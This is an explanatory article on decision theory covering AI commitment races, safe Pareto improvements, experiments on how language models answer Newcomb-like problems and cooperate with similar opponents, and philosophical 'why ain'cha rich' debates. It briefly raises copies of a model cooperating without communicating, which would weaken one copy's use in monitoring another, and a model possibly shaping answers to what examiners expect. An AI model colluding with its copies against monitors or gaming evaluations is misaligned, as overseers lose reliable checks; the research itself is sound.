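Let x be the probability Ana assigns to Ben committing. Her expected payoff is $8(1 − x) if she commits and $5(1 − x) + $2x if she waits, so she should commit if x is below 0.6. If each of them commits with probability 0.6, neither can do better by changing strategy. Both then commit 36% of the time, and each gets $3.20 on average, compared with $5 if both waited.

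Ana commits "first" if Ben learns of her commitment before he has fixed his own policy, even if hers came later by the clock. This can happen between civilisations that never meet, since each may work out what the other has decided. If their commitments clash, a trade could fail, or each could do something in its own region that the other detests. Knowing the other side's commitment before making one's own is therefore a handicap, as knowledge was for the agent who could simulate her own predictor. Kokotajlo worries that an AI would rush to commit while it still understood little about bargaining or about who else was out there.

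Agents can end up fighting even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different standards of fairness. Suppose that Ana can use all of the $10 but Ben has no use for more than $5. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could get, so Ana gets $6.67 and Ben $3.33, two-thirds of their maximums. If Ana commits to the second standard and Ben to the first, their demands add up to $11.67, so each thinks the other is a bully and they fight.

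Threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AIs, because an AI could bind itself simply by changing its code, others might find such a commitment easier to believe, and a bad reputation might not restrain a very powerful agent.

Yudkowsky replied that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparent commitment get into such races. If someone demands $6 of $10 and he considers $5 fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other side then averages slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more. He would accept a demand for $8 with a probability slightly below 5/8. If Ben followed this rule when Ana sincerely insisted on $6.67, he would give way almost three-quarters of the time, and they would fight about a quarter of the time instead of always. But the rule removes the incentive to bully only if the bully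 foresees it. Someone who has already committed without predicting Ben's response will still clash with him quite often.

### Making a clash less harmful

One remedy changes what happens when bargaining fails but leaves the bargaining itself alone. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer consider people who send representatives to bargain for them. These people can't foresee how their representatives will bargain, but they can agree to change the instructions so that everyone does at least as well as they would have otherwise. The improvement is "safe" because this is guaranteed however the bargaining goes.

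Suppose Ana and Ben agree to keep $1 each after a clash instead of destroying all $10. If their representatives take the milder penalty into account, committing becomes more tempting. Each then commits with probability 0.75, so they clash 56% of the time and the average payoff falls from $3.20 to $2.75. The agreement helps only if the representatives bargain exactly as they would if a clash still destroyed all $10. The clash rate then stays at 36% and each side averages $3.56.

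So a safe Pareto improvement reduces the losses from a clash, but it doesn't make clashes less frequent or determine who gets the $8 when there is no clash. Both sides also have to adopt compatible versions. Ana might want clashes to end with $3 for her and $1 for Ben, while Ben wants the reverse, and they would then have to bargain over that too.

DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé addressed this in 2024 for programs that can read each other's code. Their programs first work out how the bargaining would go by default, then renegotiate if both players could do better. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that renegotiates. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Each player also prefers to accept improvements at least up to the lowest payoff she could have in any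 efficient outcome. If the outcomes in the table are the only ones possible, that is $2 each after a clash. The players don't have to agree on a particular improvement beforehand to get this much, but no higher payoff can be guaranteed. If Ana and Ben could also split the money $10 to nothing, the guarantee would fall to zero. Civilisations that can't inspect each other's programs would have to infer that the other side renegotiates.

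### Conditions, delays and refusing to look

Ana could also make her commitment conditional. For instance, she could demand $5 if Ben has also committed and $8 otherwise. If Ben does the same, they split the money equally. But if Ben has committed unconditionally to $8, her demand for $5 is still incompatible with his, and if she adds a clause that lets her fall back to $2, she gives him a strong reason to commit unconditionally. Ana and Ben would then still be racing, now to set the conditions.

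A related proposal would delay when commitments become binding. At the end of the delay, each side could confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others decide. This would prevent some accidental clashes, but its proposer expected it to produce new races over those final decisions. Someone would also have to enforce the delay, which is hard to arrange between agents in different galaxies.

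Ana might instead decide not to let anything she learns about Ben's commitments change her demand. This is UDT's approach. If she settles on $5 this way and Ben studies her, he gains nothing by demanding $8. But she has then committed before looking, as the bullies do, and her choice of $5 is only as good as the beliefs she started with. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and later wrote that he was glad he couldn't really bind himself.

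In the discussion of his post, he suggested that an agent keep learning about the world in general but put off thinking about what potential exploiters might do. The agent could also have a firm rule against being exploited and refine it as it grew wiser. The rule would have to identify exploitation reliably, even when an intelligent adversary was looking for demands that the rule didn't cover.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) at first argued that an agent could resist threats simply by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days, its author found a possibly fatal flaw in the argument, but kept the much weaker hope that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

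Dai has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer about the $10 into a general decision theory, and thinks the solution might just be that everyone races as cleverly as they can, or that they race and trade in some messy mixture. Yudkowsky replied that he had only been describing properties a solution should have and didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either.

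## What people and language models choose

In Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiments, some people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma only when they didn't know the other player's move. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking". But a follower of evidential decision theory who thought the other player was similar enough to her would do the same, because her choice is evidence about the other player's move only until she learns that move.

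Experimenters can separate the two explanations by varying how alike the players are. If people reason evidentially, they should cooperate more with a partner who thinks as they do. Language models are convenient subjects because an experimenter can repeat a question many times, change one number in it, and read the reasoning that comes before the answer. Copies of the same model may also interact in practice, while for people an encounter with a copy is only hypothetical.

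### Knowing the theories and agreeing with them

In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for testing language models. *Capability* questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, have right answers that don't depend on which decision theory is correct. One of them asks whether Alice should buy and wear a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If she follows EDT, the mask helps her, because she would take everything if she saw the million but would leave the $1,000 if she couldn't see. If she follows CDT, the mask is useless, because she takes everything either way. *Attitude* questions ask what someone should do when the theories disagree, such as whether she should cooperate with an exact copy of herself who can't see her move.

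Models that did better on the capability questions tended to give EDT answers to the attitude questions. Those models are now old, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among the company's recent models. Letting a single model do more computation before it answered also raised both its capability score and its rate of EDT answers, so differences in training text between models can't be the whole explanation.

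EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all of the questions, so the results can't show that models come to see EDT as right once they understand the theories. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card for an earlier Claude model, argues that the better-informed models are moving towards some third pattern of choice, which a scale from CDT to EDT measures badly. Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses EDT. In the comments, the dataset's creators agreed that the trend fits FDT as well as EDT. They tentatively plan to measure updatelessness separately, with more questions that EDT and UDT answer differently.

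Emery Cooper, one of those creators, went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT. Sixteen also tested something else. One, for example, is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will make an agent behave more as CDT prescribes. "No" counts as the CDT answer, but someone could give it without favouring CDT. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the other 17 questions, so a hidden preference for FDT can't explain the model's answers there. In one of the 13, which resembles the smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of giving up smoking. FDT doesn't recommend that, and neither does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence, so the choice looks more like confusion than a third theory.

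There is better evidence that Mythos 5 follows FDT. Anthropic found 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend, and in 100 of them it did what it thought FDT recommended. In 90 transcripts it concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it followed FDT in 10. But only those 12 cases separate FDT from EDT, and Anthropic had no expert answers to check whether the model understood FDT correctly.

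### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, varied the stated similarity between the players directly. Nine language models played a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which both players score 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector scores 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Each model was told to maximise its own points and that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, meaning how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten samples at each level.

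When the instructions left out similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection whatever instructions it received. Six of the other eight models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further.

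The first of the two main kinds of reasoning in the transcripts is the dominance argument. When GPT-5.4 mini was told that its opponent was 100% similar, it observed that defecting scores more against either move, and added that both players would defect because they reason the same way. Unlike Hofstadter's superrational players, it used this expectation only to predict the result of a choice it had already made. Claude Haiku sometimes argued the same way at 100% similarity, which may be why it eventually became less cooperative as similarity increased.

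The second kind is an expected-value calculation that treats the similarity as the probability that the opponent makes the same choice. The model then has to assume something about what the opponent does otherwise. Most often the models assumed that it would defect, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. The expected scores are:

| Stated similarity | Cooperate | Defect, if the opponent otherwise defects | Defect, if the opponent otherwise does the opposite |
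|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On the first assumption, cooperating is better above 50% similarity. Gemini 3 Flash worked out that this threshold holds whatever an independent opponent does, because defecting against a fixed move always gains one point. On the second assumption, the threshold is 75%. Claude Haiku used the second assumption when it cooperated at 80%, comparing an expected 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting. Two models can both reason as EDT recommends and still choose differently at 60%, because "60% similar" leaves open what happens the other 40% of the time.

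Kundu and colleagues also changed the scores. If each player gets 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates, the first calculation favours cooperating when the similarity is above 20%. With 7 extra points, the threshold is 10%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B almost always cooperated once the similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the scores by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it hardly changed the models' choices. With more reasoning, Gemini also switched more sharply between defecting and cooperating.

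A model that cared about its opponent would also cooperate more as the benefit to the opponent grew. The researchers looked for such motives by having another language model sort the reasons in the transcripts. Self-interest was important at every level of similarity, and superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of transcripts. Concern for the players' combined score was mostly absent. So most of the cooperation seems to have come from models that expected to benefit from it.

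Other results fit the calculation less well. Being 30% different should mean the same as being 70% similar, but when the instructions gave the difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku defected throughout. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B cooperated at least some of the time when they were told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. They behaved a little like the people in the 1992 experiments, who cooperated while they lacked a piece of information.

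The models also did worse with more than one partner. In a three-player game, each player could keep a point or contribute it to a pool, which was multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. Of the five models tested, only Gemini contributed at high rates once the similarity reached 60%. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity to each partner, the chance that *both* contribute along with the model is only 25%. But a contributor doesn't need both partners to join in to break even. It gives up a point, gets half a point back from its own contribution, and can expect another half-point for each partner who also contributes, so the break-even similarity is still 50%. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires adding up such effects over a vast number of agents, so a model that makes mistakes with two partners is a poor guide to it.

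### Similar in what respect

The earlier experiments did not explain where the percentage came from. In further experiments, the researchers told the models that it came from comparing the two agents' answers on one of ten tests. Seven were existing tests on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality, career interests and expert knowledge, and they included the Newcomb-like questions. The eighth was the similarity game. The last two compared random coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had generated for each agent, so they had nothing to do with how either agent thinks.

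The choice of test made little difference. Claude Haiku became more consistent when the instructions named a test, and cooperated at high rates from about 60% upwards whichever test was named. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified matching coin tosses and die rolls as irrelevant, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the match was perfect. Kundu and colleagues compare this to a 2004 study by Burger and colleagues, in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

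Under EDT, similarity is a reason to cooperate only if it makes matching choices more likely, and matching coin tosses don't do that. A model that cooperates because of them seems to be responding to the word "similar". More charitably, the instructions also stated that the tosses showed the other agent's decision-making to be X% similar, and a trusting model could have accepted that claim without checking whether the tosses supported it. This only partly excuses the models, because the instructions also told them to think hard about how much the test mattered.

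The researchers then measured similarity for real. Five models answered 150 questions from each of four tests. One score was the rate at which two models gave the same answers. For the other, each model read its opponent's answers and explanations, without seeing its own, and estimated how similar they were. The models then played the dilemma knowing only the score. Their average points, where 1 means that everyone defected and 2 that everyone cooperated, were:

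| Test | Similarity from matching answers | Similarity as the models judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models often disagreed on the expert questions, so the first method gave low similarity scores there and nearly all the models defected. When they judged similarity for themselves on the same test, they rated each other as highly similar and cooperated much more. This raised the average, but cooperating on that basis is risky for an agent that may meet GPT-5.4 mini, which defects no matter how similar it believes its opponent is.

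For cooperation, being the same model may matter less than reasoning alike. Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), whom Kundu and colleagues cite, told models only whether the other player would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended on expecting the other player to reason the same way, not on being the same model.

### Real stakes and familiar puzzles

The models in these games were told to maximise points that couldn't be exchanged for anything. An agent spending a user's money would have different instructions and considerations. Anthropic tests which decision theory models favour because their answers might indicate how future models will treat copies of themselves. Models that lean towards EDT might cooperate with each other without communicating. That could make it easier for other agents to cooperate with them, but harder to use one copy to monitor another.

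Training might also teach a model to act differently from how it answers. Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning favours CDT, because many of its algorithms select actions that *cause* high reward. If so, attitude questions could detect a preference for EDT or FDT that a model picked up from what people have written about Newcomb's problem, without revealing that the model still acts as CDT recommends in the kinds of task it was trained on.

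The puzzles are part of the training text, which makes a model's answers hard to interpret, as one of Mythos 5's transcripts shows. The question was a version of XOR blackmail in which an agent who receives a letter can pay $100 million, or refuse and face a scandal costing $150 million. Mythos 5 set out the arguments on both sides and decided against paying. It then identified the puzzle as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled that they favour refusing, and wrote, "The expected answer: No." Its reasoning is good, but it is the same as the paper's. The model may have worked the problem out, remembered the solution, or given the answer it thought the examiners wanted, and Anthropic allows that the model's awareness of being tested may have played a part.

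More computation makes models agree with EDT more often, which might be because they are reasoning or because they have longer to recall what they have read. At the highest setting, Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its transcripts. Experiments with altered scores are harder to pass from memory, because a model is unlikely to have read that it should start cooperating at 20% similarity in one version of a game and at 10% in another. Kundu and colleagues warn that publishing experiments with invented similarity scores could make later ones less valid, once models have learned about them.

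## What the cases share and whether they are fair tests

Counting what people or models choose can't show which choice is right. Philosophers more often compare the theories' recommendations across many cases, or ask which theory's followers end up better off. The table gives the recommendations, assuming that predictors are accurate enough, and agents similar enough, for the link to matter. A question mark means an entry is disputed or depends on details of the case. Threats have two rows because CDT and EDT disagree in only one of them.

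| Case | What links choice and prediction | What the agent knows | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, statistical predictor | Traits that correlate with choices | Neither her group nor what is in the box | Both boxes | One box (?) | Both boxes (?) | Both boxes (?) |
| Newcomb, simulating predictor | The predictor runs a copy of her | Not whether she is the copy | One box (?) | One box | One box | One box |
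| Prisoner's dilemma with a distant copy | Both run the same program | Not what the copy does | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Counterfactual mugging | Omega forecasts how she would respond to losing | She has lost the toss | Refuse | Refuse | Pay (?) | Pay (?) |
| ECL | Many agents reason in similar ways | Only general facts about who may exist | Don't help | Help (?) | Help (?) | Help (?) |
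| Programs that read each other's code | Each program examines the other | Not which program the other person submits | FairBot (?) | FairBot (?) | FairBot (?) | FairBot (?) |
| Acausal trade | Each side works out the other's policy | Not whether the partner exists or gives | Keep everything (?) | Give (?) | Give (?) | Give (?) |
| Extortion by a predictor | The extortionist forecasts whether she would pay | The threat has arrived | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
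| XOR blackmail | The predictor forecasts her reply before writing | The letter has arrived | Refuse | Pay (?) | Refuse | Refuse |

In the prisoner's dilemma with a distant copy, CDT disagrees with the other three theories because the agent's act is correlated with the copy's act, which she doesn't cause and hasn't yet observed. When a predictor uses a simulation, CDT agrees with the others if the chooser might be the simulation, because the simulated chooser's act helps determine what goes in the boxes. The theories also agree about programs that read each other's code, because the code a person submits affects what the other program does. All four recommend submitting FairBot if the other person is likely to submit a program that cooperates with it.

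EDT disagrees with FDT and UDT when the agent has already learned what her choice would otherwise have been evidence about. In counterfactual mugging she has seen how the coin landed, and in ordinary extortion she has received the threat, so EDT agrees with CDT. FDT and UDT still take into account what her policy would have brought about. They also disagree with EDT in XOR blackmail, where she doesn't know whether she has termites. Her reply is evidence about the termites, which is enough for EDT, but whether she has them depends on neither her act nor her decision procedure.

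Most of the question marks beside FDT and UDT, including those for the statistician's forecast, ECL and acausal trade, reflect uncertainty about how much of a correlation comes from shared reasoning. In counterfactual mugging, it is unclear which prior the agent should use. EDT's entries depend on what the agent already knows about herself and, for ECL, on how well her choices correlate with those of agents who have different values. CDT can recommend trade if the agent's partner may be simulating her.

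### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend the evidentialist argument based on this difference. As Weatherson (2024) sets out their reasoning in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, one-boxing has a higher average return, and everyone can see this beforehand, so CDT recommends a foreseeably worse option. They conclude that it is rational to do what CDT forbids.

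The standard reply comes from Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. In his view, they are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational": if someone is good at predicting irrational choices and rewards them in advance, irrational people will get rich.

Lewis hoped one-boxers would accept at least that last sentence, but he found that they can consistently reject it. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave a million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT recommends it. The same goes for two-boxing. If the two choices are equally good by EDT's standard, neither is irrational, so he never leaves a million and two-boxing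 is better by $1,000. Every case therefore leads to a contradiction. A follower of EDT can never expect a rich reward for the choice she considers irrational, whereas a follower of CDT does expect one in Newcomb's problem. Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends Lewis's side with a variation in which the opaque box holds a million if an observer judged that the chooser has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both. The one-boxers get rich because of their eye colour, despite their choice. Everyone should still take both boxes, even according to EDT, since people know the colour of their own eyes. Wells thinks the same is true if Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers usually have. An evidentialist can answer that people don't know whether they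 have the property until they choose, but that answer is about evidence, and the observed difference in wealth doesn't strengthen it.

One way to test whether a decision theory makes its followers rich is to imagine assigning theories to people at random, as in a medical trial. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) applies this test to Newcomb's problem. Let e be how much giving someone EDT instead of CDT raises the probability that her opaque box is full. She gains $1,000,000e on average and gives up $1,000, so EDT makes her richer on average only if e is above 0.001. If the predictor detects people's decision theories directly, e is close to 1. If it goes by eye colour or birthplace, e is zero and CDT leaves her $1,000 richer. Comparing the wealth of people who already hold the two theories doesn't reveal e.

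Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, thinks such comparisons always assume what they are meant to prove. People who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody should buy a first-class ticket to get rich. We can learn about rationality from a comparison only if everyone in it faces the same choice, and the theories differ on what counts as the same choice. Ahmed groups people by what they know when they choose, and finds that one-boxers do better. Two-boxers do better under Schwarz's grouping, which is by everything outside people's control, including the contents of the box. Defenders of FDT put people who see a full box in the same group as people who see an empty one. Schwarz admits he has no neutral argument for his own grouping.

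### Cases where followers of EDT end up poorer

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius invented a bet on baseball in which EDT does worse than CDT. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If she will win, she gets $2 by betting on the Red Sox instead of $1, and if she will lose, she loses $1 instead of $2, so under EDT she bets on the Red Sox either way. She loses 70 cents on average, while an agent who follows CDT bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents on average.

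Ahmed replies that betting on the Red Sox isn't *foreseeably* worse for someone who has heard the prediction. If she knows she will win, she can expect $2 from a bet on the Red Sox and only $1 from a bet on the Yankees. Schwarz accepts this but points out that Ahmed is now judging each bet by its expected payoff given the agent's evidence and her act, which is EDT's own standard.

Wells offers a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. A woman must take the box, and can either have it for nothing or pay $3,000 for it. She should obviously take it for nothing, which is worth $1,000 on average. But a predictor, which we can assume is perfect, has forecast whether she will pay and has set a light accordingly:

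| | Box holds the cheque | Box holds the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: she pays | On or off, by a coin toss | Off |
| Forecast: she doesn't pay | On | On or off, by a coin toss |

She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

If she looks and the light is on, paying for the box makes her certain to gain $3,000, because a box she pays for can't contain the bill. If she doesn't pay, there is one chance in three that it contains the bill, and she gains about $2,667 on average. Under EDT she therefore pays. If the light is off, she loses about $3,667 on average by paying and exactly $4,000 by not paying, so she pays in that case too. A follower of EDT can foresee that looking will lead her to pay, which loses $2,000 on average, so she prefers to spend $2,000 to avoid looking and then take the box for free, which loses $1,000 on average in total. A follower of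 CDT looks, ignores the light and gains $1,000 on average.

Ahmed objects that the two women don't start in the same position, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer expects an empty one. If this difference excuses EDT in Wells's case, it also excuses CDT in Newcomb's problem.

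Weatherson's own example avoids the objection. A woman sees how a fair coin lands and says "up" or "down" to a demon, who then guesses the result. The demon has already predicted her strategy, and guesses at random if her word tells it nothing. Her payoffs, in points, are:

| Coin and word | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
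| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" on heads. On tails, a follower of EDT says "down". The demon will have foreseen this and will guess correctly, so she gets 44. If she said "up" and the demon had foreseen it, she would get an average of 34, the mean of 40 and 28. Over many games she averages 42. A follower of the version of CDT that Dmitri Gallow defends says "up" on tails too. The demon then learns nothing from her word, and she averages 127.

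Most of that 127 comes from the 400. If that payoff were below 60, the follower of EDT would do better. But the 400 is available only on heads, where both women say "up". They disagree only about tails, and the 400 has no bearing on what to do there. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently appeal to average wealth. He leaves open whether defenders of FDT can, since they judge a choice partly by situations the agent is no longer in.

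### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every possible problem. They claim that FDT succeeds in *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons. A problem would be unfair if it rewarded only people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", which always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet.

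For any theory X, it is easy to build an unfair problem in which a predictor gives $100 to everyone except followers of X, who get nothing whatever they do. In *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic of FDT imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes the theory. The reply is that one could invent such a world for any theory, so the example is no argument against FDT in particular.

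Excluding games that pay people for how they reason doesn't solve the problem, however. Suppose there are two buttons, and the predictor pays $100 to anyone who presses the one that X does *not* recommend. If X recommends one button, its followers press it and get nothing, while anyone who presses the other gets $100. If X recommends randomising, the predictor can pay for the less likely button, so that followers of X average at most $50. The game is designed to make followers of X do badly, even though the payoff depends only on which button a person presses.

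Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game, which punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. They consider it unfair, and would compare an FDT agent's score in it with a CDT agent's score in a game that punishes acting like a CDT agent. But they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem. William MacAskill replies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that success in a class of problems nobody can define, or show to be important, is weak evidence. He adds that each theory defines expected utility in its own way, so its defenders can always say it recommends the act with the highest expected utility.

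He also doubts that one can draw a line between a predictor and a mere regularity. In his example, a certain brain state makes people take one box and also, through some physical process, puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats the brain state like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. If someone instead looks at the brain state and puts the money in by hand, FDT presumably recommends taking one box, although the only change is that the process runs through an observer. If the observer is then made simpler in tiny steps, FDT's recommendation must change suddenly at some point.

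CDT's advice can also flip when an agent becomes slightly more confident about what causes what, so the sudden change isn't a serious objection to FDT. But FDT still lacks a measure of similarity between algorithms, which makes it hard to know where its advice flips.

### Extracting money from followers of CDT

A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem fails to get rich but never loses money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a follower of CDT knowingly accepts a losing deal. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so he loses 25 cents on average. A follower of EDT would buy nothing.

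Under CDT he treats the contents as fixed. The seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box is full. His credences that each box is full must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, and he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller can also make him lose for certain. On the day before the sale, after making her prediction, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. He expects that he would otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers. Followers of CDT usually excuse a change of mind in Newcomb's problem by saying that they lose control over the boxes when the predictor scans them. Here the prediction comes before both decisions, and nothing relevant happens between them.

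The seller needs very little accuracy, which weakens the defence that nobody could predict a follower of CDT well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He then values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, while she pays out about 95 cents on average. People are often more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. The man might come out ahead if he could toss an unpredictable coin, but the seller could empty the boxes whenever she saw him tossing one.

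In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that the man shouldn't rely on the credences he had before he started deliberating. On Schwarz's version of CDT, an option has to look best at the moment of choice. The more the man leans towards a box, the more confident he becomes that it is empty, so he can't settle on either box. He can't settle on buying nothing either, since both boxes would then probably be full, so he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the man's indecision will end, the man makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents.

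If the seller can foresee how the buyer will break a tie, no choice is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing would then be better, or perhaps that rationality would neither permit nor forbid any choice. This is a gap for computer programs, because a seller who has read a deterministic program's code can foresee how it will break a tie.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changing CDT. A man who chose a whole policy on the first day would refuse to pay the 20 cents, but choosing this way wouldn't help him if the seller offered only the boxes. A more promising change lets him consider several probability distributions at once and judge each option by the one under which it looks worst. Each box is probably empty under at least one of these distributions, so he buys neither. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better by $1,000 under every distribution.

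Schwarz finds a case of Gallow's harder to answer. Three boxes stand in a circle. A reliable predictor puts nothing in the box it expects a woman to end up with, $100 in the next box round and a $100 debt in the one before. After picking a box, she can pay $60 to exchange it for the next. If the predictor expects her to exchange, her box holds the debt and the next is empty. If it expects her to keep her box, hers is empty and the next holds $100. Either way, the next box is worth $100 more than hers, so under CDT she pays the $60. She then almost certainly ends up with an empty box, as she would have if she had kept the first one. Schwarz replies that the set-up disadvantages her, as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor starts followers of CDT with a debt and followers of EDT with an empty box. This is Lewis's answer again, but it is less comfortable here because the woman pays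 $60 and still ends up with an empty box.

### Managing the news

The corresponding complaint against EDT is Lewis's charge that its followers manage the news. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem can't establish it, because FDT also recommends taking one box, without giving any weight to what the act is evidence for. A better test is a case like XOR blackmail, where a follower of EDT pays for good news and CDT and FDT both recommend against paying.

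A follower of EDT will also pay to avoid news, as she would with the statistician's groups. Suppose that a 90% reliable predictor has filled the boxes and that the chooser will see inside the opaque one unless she pays a fee. Wells calculates that she would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she would take both boxes if she looked and only one if she didn't. Her fee at least stops her from making a later choice that she now hopes not to make, while John, who rigs the light to make his torture seem less likely, has no such choice to prevent.

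*Newcomb University* (Elga 2019) is a short play that presents embarrassing results for both theories. Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger into electrical outlets that scan the brain of anyone who approaches. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, it shocks him whether or not he does, but the shock is slightly worse if he doesn't. If it predicts that he won't, it is harmless and plays a pleasant tune if he does. Touching is better in both cases, so he touches every outlet and always gets a shock, while visitors who walk past never get one.

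Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at a visitor for the visitor's benefit. A predictor gave the visitor twenty shocks last week if it expected the professor not to fire today, and none if it expected her to fire. If the professor fires, the visitor will therefore probably have had one shock in total rather than twenty. The visitor offers to say what happened last week, but the professor covers her ears, because either answer would persuade her not to fire, and the predictor would have foreseen that.

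Both professors seem absurd, but they face the same problem, so anyone who would walk past the outlets to get fewer shocks should also fire the gun. FDT doesn't avoid the apparent absurdity, because it also recommends that Evidentia fire if the predictor models her decision. Elga concludes that defenders of CDT or EDT must explain why the intuition against their theory is mistaken. He suggests, citing Adam Bales, that readers may not fully believe the story. If Causey suspects strongly enough that the outlets are ordinary, he shouldn't touch them under CDT, and if Evidentia suspects that the predictor is only a smoke detector, she shouldn't fire under EDT.

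### Acts, dispositions and designs

Arguments about who ends up rich often mix up three questions: what it is rational to do when the boxes are already full or empty, what disposition is best to have, and what procedure an engineer should build into an agent that will face such problems. Suppose an engineer is writing a program for Newcomb's problem, and a predictor will later read its code and be right 99% of the time. A one-boxing program will earn $990,000 on average and a two-boxing program $11,000. Engineers who follow CDT, EDT and FDT should all write the one-boxing program, because the code helps cause the prediction. A two-boxer can accept this and still think the program will choose irrationally.

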